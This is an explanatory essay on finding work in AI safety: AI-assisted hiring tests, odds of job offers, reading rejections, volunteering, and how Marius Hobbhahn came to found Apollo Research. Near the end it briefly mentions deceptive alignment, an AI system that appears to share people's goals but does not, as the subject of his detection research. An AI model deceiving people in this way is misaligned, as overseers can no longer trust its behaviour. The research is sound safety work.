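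Hume didn't want to ban AI, because Anthropic's engineers use it in their jobs. He eventually switched to programming puzzles with a tiny and very unusual set of instructions, and Opus 4.5 failed them. He regretted that the new test was less like the job. That was in January 2026, and AI models have improved since. Apollo's short, realistic take-home task resembles the kind of test Hume had to give up, so Apollo's interviews probably matter more than they used to.

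Interviewers can still ask applicants to explain what they built. Druga, Darlow and Jones, who interview applicants for research jobs at the company Sakana AI, have found that many can build complex systems with modern tools, but far fewer can explain why they made each design choice or what the limitations are. Employers told MATS that their senior engineers got much more out of AI agents because they noticed when the code was badly designed, whereas junior engineers often accepted it and ended up with tangled code that someone had to rewrite. These employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They also expected research taste (the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance) to become more important.

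Research taste may be hard to see in a CV. Applicants' scores on the MATS exercise on judging a research idea were almost unrelated to the scores for their written materials (a correlation of 0.03). MATS reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade on the exercise and 12% of those with the bottom grade. This shows that mentors wanted people who did well on the exercise, but not that those people went on to do better research.

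It still makes more sense to use AI agents in a project, and be ready to defend every decision, than to avoid them. Apollo Research now expects "fluent, daily use of AI tools and coding agents", and someone who wrote everything by hand wouldn't show that skill.

It is less clear whether other employers will share Apollo's preference for authorship over credentials. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Adopting Copilot was easier when a company's GitHub contract came up for review, so the study compared companies with earlier and later reviews. Among companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% after a year. These companies hired the same number of experienced engineers, but those they hired had about 1.3 more years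 of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate.

These were mostly large companies outside AI safety, and the data end in June 2025, before the enterprise launch of more capable tools such as Claude Code. If AI safety organisations react in the same way, a good project will still help one beginner beat another to a job, but it won't increase the number of junior jobs.

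## Choosing where to apply and reading the replies

Even applicants with good work to show get more rejections than offers, so they have to decide which jobs are worth applying for and what to do if nobody hires them. Hobbhahn made these decisions in a planning document before his own search in 2022, which he describes in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*. The document took him 10 to 20 hours at most, and he especially recommends writing one to people looking for their first job.

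### The planning document

Hobbhahn started with his CV and tried to judge how a reviewer would interpret each achievement. He then listed his strengths and weaknesses, using his own impressions and past feedback, and wrote down the pros and cons of every organisation he could imagine working for. Next he chose a default path to follow if every application failed, which was independent research and learning new skills. Finally, he ranked the organisations by priority, estimated his chance of an offer from each, and crossed out any that he liked less than the default path, which left five or six.

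He sent the document to a few trusted friends before applying anywhere. Many of them mentioned similar strengths, which he had never recognised because he thought other people were oddly bad at those things. Their feedback changed how he wrote his applications and what he emphasised in interviews.

Writing out the case for and against each organisation also showed Hobbhahn that some didn't suit his research plans or skills, and that he had wanted to apply there for status. A famous employer is harder to justify when compared with the default path of independent research than with other employers, because independent research carries little status and its appeal depends on the work. If he preferred his own research to what he would do at a famous organisation, an offer from it was no use to him, because he would either turn it down or take a worse job for the name.

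Having a default path also calmed him, since he was happy with even the worst outcome. But his worst outcome was fairly comfortable. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, he received a nine-month stipend of $30,103 in 2022, or about $3,300 a month, for independent safety research alongside his PhD. Someone without a grant or savings may need a default path that pays, such as staying in an ordinary job. More AI safety jobs will then be better than their default, so they will have more places to apply than Hobbhahn did.

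### The odds of at least one offer

Hobbhahn estimated a 5% to 20% chance of an offer from each organisation, and about a 50% chance of at least one offer overall. These estimates are consistent if the outcomes are independent, so that one employer's decision doesn't affect the odds of an offer from another. If each of n applications has a chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one offer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 12.5%, the middle of his range, five applications give a 49% chance and six give 55%. The result depends heavily on p, since six applications give a 26% chance if p is 5% and a 74% chance if p is 20%.

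He got no offers, which would happen about half the time at these odds, so the result doesn't show that he misjudged his chances. Seeing the 50% figure also made him plan the default path in much more detail.

A friend of his compared applying for jobs to flipping a coin again and again. Each flip has a low chance of coming up heads, but a single success is a big win, and then you can stop flipping for a while. Hobbhahn found this helpful because it makes rejection normal and gives people a reason to keep going. However, it overstates the odds if the same weakness causes every rejection. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 50% chance of having a flaw that every employer will notice and reject. Without the flaw, each application has a 25% chance. Any single application still has a 12.5% chance overall, but extra applications now help much less:

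| Applications | Chance of an offer if results are independent | Chance of an offer with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 55% | 41% |
| 20 | 93% | 50% |

Few real flaws are this decisive, and employers want different things, so most people probably fall somewhere between the two columns. But Hobbhahn's own view of hiring points towards the last column, because the more accurately employers judge applicants, the more similar one person's results will be. His advice to apply more widely therefore works best when the jobs differ, since a weakness that rules someone out of research engineering may not matter in policy.

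### When to apply

For a while, Hobbhahn felt he needed to prepare a lot more before applying, but he came to think this was mostly a mistake. He thought the bar for applying was lower than many people assume, especially those with imposter syndrome. His own test was whether he would take the job if offered it and expected to pass the screening stage. He added that even this might be too strict, and that people in doubt should just apply.

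The second half of the test is a problem for insecure people because it requires them to predict their own success. They may fail it for the same reason they were holding back. CV screening is also noisy, as Nanda pointed out, so even a well-informed guess could easily be wrong.

In *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, Michael and Akash recommend much less deliberation. An initial form often takes 30 to 120 minutes, so they think people should usually fill it in and save the hard thinking for a long work test or an offer. They suggest about 20 applications a year for someone who is looking and about 5 for someone who isn't, though they admit that both numbers feel made up. By their time estimate, the 10 to 20 hours Hobbhahn spent on his document would be enough to fill in between 5 and 40 forms.

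Michael's search supports the idea that people predict offers badly. In 2019 he applied for about 20 roles and received two offers, both for jobs he hadn't expected to suit him. One employer changed the role to fit him. He was happy to accept either, and the one he took eventually led to work closer to his original aim. Someone who crossed out doubtful jobs at the start, as Hobbhahn did, could have missed both.

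The two approaches are closer than they look, because Michael and Akash also think it is worth spending time on what types of work to look for. Hobbhahn wrote one document for his whole search rather than deliberating over every vacancy. It seems sensible to plan the direction carefully and then decide quickly on individual jobs. Ruling out a job because its daily work is unappealing is much safer than ruling it out because an offer seems unlikely.

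### What each stage can teach

Hobbhahn thought applying was worthwhile partly for the information. Organisations' public writing usually runs three to six months behind their work, but an applicant can hear about current plans in the screening call. This helped him decide whether his aims matched an organisation's.

He used technical interviews to gauge the skill level employers wanted. If the questions felt easy, his basic skills were probably good enough, and if they felt hard, he needed more practice. For research interviews, he prepared by asking himself what he wanted the other scientists to know about him.

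One of Hobbhahn's most useful interviews was a final interview that he failed. The interviewer asked detailed questions about the alignment problem, and Hobbhahn couldn't answer some of them. He knew immediately afterwards that he would be rejected, but the gaps in his answers made him think harder about the problem, and he changed his research agenda as a result.

Applicants can also judge the employer. Hobbhahn asked about plans and office culture, and he thought less of an organisation if its interviews were badly designed or the interviewer obviously didn't care. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes an experienced applicant who completed weeks of applications and work tests, then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with their earlier submission.

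A failed application may still lead to a job later. One commenter on Michael and Akash's post, who had worked on many hiring rounds, regularly searched Open Philanthropy's past applicants when filling jobs there or elsewhere. Open Philanthropy had hired people it had previously rejected. Another rejected applicant got a think tank job through the commenter, and that job soon led to a very influential role in the White House.

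### How much to read into a rejection

Hobbhahn treated rejection without an interview as a sign that the applicant might not be ready, and rejection in the final round as a sign that they were close to getting hired. He wouldn't conclude much from the final-round decision, since chance plays a part.

How much an early rejection should lower an applicant's confidence depends largely on how many people the employer cuts. Suppose an employer interviews 30% of capable applicants and 10% of the rest, and an applicant starts out 50% sure of being capable. A rejection should lower that confidence only to 44%, because the employer turns away most people in both groups. An invitation to interview should raise it to 75%. So a person who is rejected in the final round should usually end up more confident than before applying.

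Several rejections are stronger evidence than one. With the same figures, five early rejections would lower the 50% to about 22% if each employer's mistakes were independent. They may not be, since a badly written CV can put off all five. In a reply to Hobbhahn's post, Nanda recommended that people who keep failing at this stage show their CV and some recent applications to a friend, ideally one who has hired people or knows the field. This is a quick check to make before spending six months on new skills.

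Hobbhahn was disappointed by every rejection, even when he agreed that the other candidate was better. To present a clear research plan, he had to imagine himself working at the organisation, and after each rejection he had to give up that idea and start again elsewhere. He still considered rejections minor in the long run. For people too afraid to apply, he suggested having a friend there when they send the application. *When in doubt, apply* is by someone who had at least 10 rejections for jobs and grants in effective altruism, a movement closely linked to AI safety, and about 100 elsewhere, and who coped much as Hobbhahn did, with back-up plans and close friends to talk to.

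### Silence and long processes

The lessons Hobbhahn describes come mostly from interviews, so only applicants who get one can learn them. Apollo Research gives no feedback on CVs or screening calls. Rejected applicants may reapply after six months, or sooner if their experience or skills have changed substantially. The six-month wait matches Hobbhahn's suggestion to spend about that long building skills, but applicants who got no feedback have to guess which ones.

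Apollo tries to be quick and aims for new staff to start within three months of applying. Career changers have described much longer processes elsewhere, including the one with eight stages over eight months, and say they often got little or no explanation at the end. Even successful searches can take a lot of time. *Applying to EA orgs?* (Farestvedt and Williamson, 2025) mentions a recruiter who applied to 16 effective altruism organisations and spent more than 100 hours on the search, despite having already held four part-time roles in the movement.

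Silence from employers is common in other fields too. *Job Seekers Are Getting Ghosted in Record Numbers* (Small, 2026) reports that 53% of job seekers had an employer stop responding in the past year, a three-year high. A small organisation may also not have time to write hundreds of individual replies.

But employers can give better feedback with little effort. gergo (2026), in *Giving scalable feedback to job applicants (BC #16)*, published a rejection email sent to everyone turned down early for a director role at ENAIS, a group that helps build the AI safety field. The email listed what the strongest candidates had in common and the common reasons for rejection. Some people, for instance, had an impressive record but no experience in AI safety fieldbuilding, while others had that experience but less than about three years of other work experience. Applicants couldn't be sure which reason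 applied to them, but could probably make a good guess.

When an employer sends nothing like this, a first-stage application is mainly a low-effort chance at a job, and applicants shouldn't expect to learn much from it, so it makes sense to keep their answers short and their CV reusable. A long work test deserves more thought, and applicants can fairly ask beforehand whether the employer gives feedback on it.

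### "Stop Applying And Get To Work"

In late 2025, *Stop Applying And Get To Work* offered rival advice. Its author had spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, and concluded that beginners could hardly get entry-level positions any more. The post recommends changing strategy entirely, but only for people who expect very powerful AI soon, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves, and have enough money to fall back on.

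Such people should choose the risk they most want to reduce and one to three promising ways of reducing it. They should then find out who is already working on these and offer specific help for free. The author complains that people who apply repeatedly are practising looking competent when they could be doing something useful. A commenter on another forum's copy of the post added that a volunteer who is good at the job contributes to an organisation's work, while an applicant takes up its time.

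Volunteering can lead to a position. Plex, who encouraged the post, once handed over Alignment Ecosystem Development, the organisation behind the resources on AISafety.com, to a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while. But it doesn't always, or at least not quickly. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes six months of treating paid web design as a side project while volunteering for AISafety.com and one other group. Marais had redesigned a page for the first and an entire site for the second, and by June had promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

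Many people can't afford to try, as several commenters on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* pointed out. One had seen people pressured to quit jobs or degrees even though it would put their families in financial trouble. Another recommended having enough savings to last at least six months, and preferably a year, beyond the planned time without work, and advised against doing this as a first job. A commenter on Marais's post worried that the field was selecting people who could stand long uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Marais had also heard talk of exploitation, an obvious danger when people believe a cause is urgent and have to work for free to get in.

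When asked about money, the author replied that applications are unpaid too, so people could spend those hours on a project instead. That is a good answer for someone with a job who fills in applications in the evenings, but it doesn't help anyone who would have to give up a salary. Commenters thought four to eight hours a week could be enough to start. One commenter objected that lobbying and policy advocacy are hard to do without the right contacts and credentials, and that a newcomer could do harm. The author had smaller jobs in mind, such as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website.

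Hobbhahn agrees with much of this. He also told people to start projects without asking permission, and he would have been content to do his own research if nobody hired him. The main difference is that Hobbhahn applied to a few places first and kept independent work as the fallback, while the post makes independent work the main plan and applications secondary. Its author still wouldn't discourage someone with a good chance at a particular job from applying. For most people, a handful of well-chosen applications alongside a part-time project would fit both approaches without requiring them to quit anything.

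### Caring about the daily work

Both approaches depend on people knowing what they want to work on. Hobbhahn thought that status, money or fashion could keep someone going for a couple of months, but that they would become frustrated and less productive once the work got difficult. He didn't think caring about AI safety in general was enough either. He knew of people who would take any job connected to the cause, and he warned people to think again before joining an organisation whose research agenda they doubted.

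Hobbhahn asked himself, "Would I do this work if nobody cared?" He didn't require anyone to love the task itself, a standard that might rule out nearly every operations job. The task could be a small step towards something they cared about, or a way of learning for another project. He also made exceptions for beginners, who don't yet know what they care about and should explore, and accepted that people have to make practical compromises. He thought taking a job partly for the CV was fine in moderation, but saw consistently not caring about the work as a warning sign.

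Hobbhahn decided to work on experiments to detect deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share people's goals but doesn't. He planned to do this at any organisation that hired him, and otherwise on a grant or his own savings. He found this plan freeing and said he improved faster afterwards. This is one person's experience, and he had a stipend, so it can't show how well the approach works for others.

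It also led him to start Apollo, because nobody was working on exactly the problem he thought most important. In its founding announcement, Apollo Research (2023) described detecting deception in real AI models as the biggest and most tractable step towards addressing it. After the rejections of 2022, he added to his independent work by joining the winter cohort of MATS, which also requires an application. In MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the programme let future colleagues get to know each other and each other's research before committing to anything.
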